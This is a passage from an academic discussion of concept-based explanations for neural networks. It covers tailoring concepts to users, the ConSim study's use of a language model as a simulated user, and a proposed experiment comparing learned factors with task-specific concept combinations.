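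Researchers have also done little to fit concepts to individual users, although a doctor and a patient may need different ones. Furby and colleagues mention a study in which people identified widely varying concepts in the same data, and these worked less well in a model than concepts the model had found. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) describe a method that offers an expert several sets of predictive concepts to choose from. The method found four of five predefined concepts in health records without labels for them, but this doesn't show whether experts would choose well or make better decisions afterwards.

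Language models can stand in for users when a study would need too many people. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues gave a language model a text classifier's answers along with concept explanations, then asked it to predict the classifier's answers on new texts. The new texts came without explanations, which could have given the answers away. This is a stricter test of prediction than adding up scores for the participant. But a language model may not have the difficulty people have with long lists or unfamiliar concepts, so this method cannot show which concepts people would understand.

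The same procedure could be used to compare the two kinds of concept directly. One group would learn about a network through factors such as shape and position, and another through combinations of factors built for the network's task. Both groups would then predict the network's answers on new images without explanations. Repeating the test with a network trained on a different question about the same images would show whether people who had learned the factors could reuse them. The order of the questions could also be varied, because the experiment with Martian cells suggests that people who learn a combination first may no longer see its parts.
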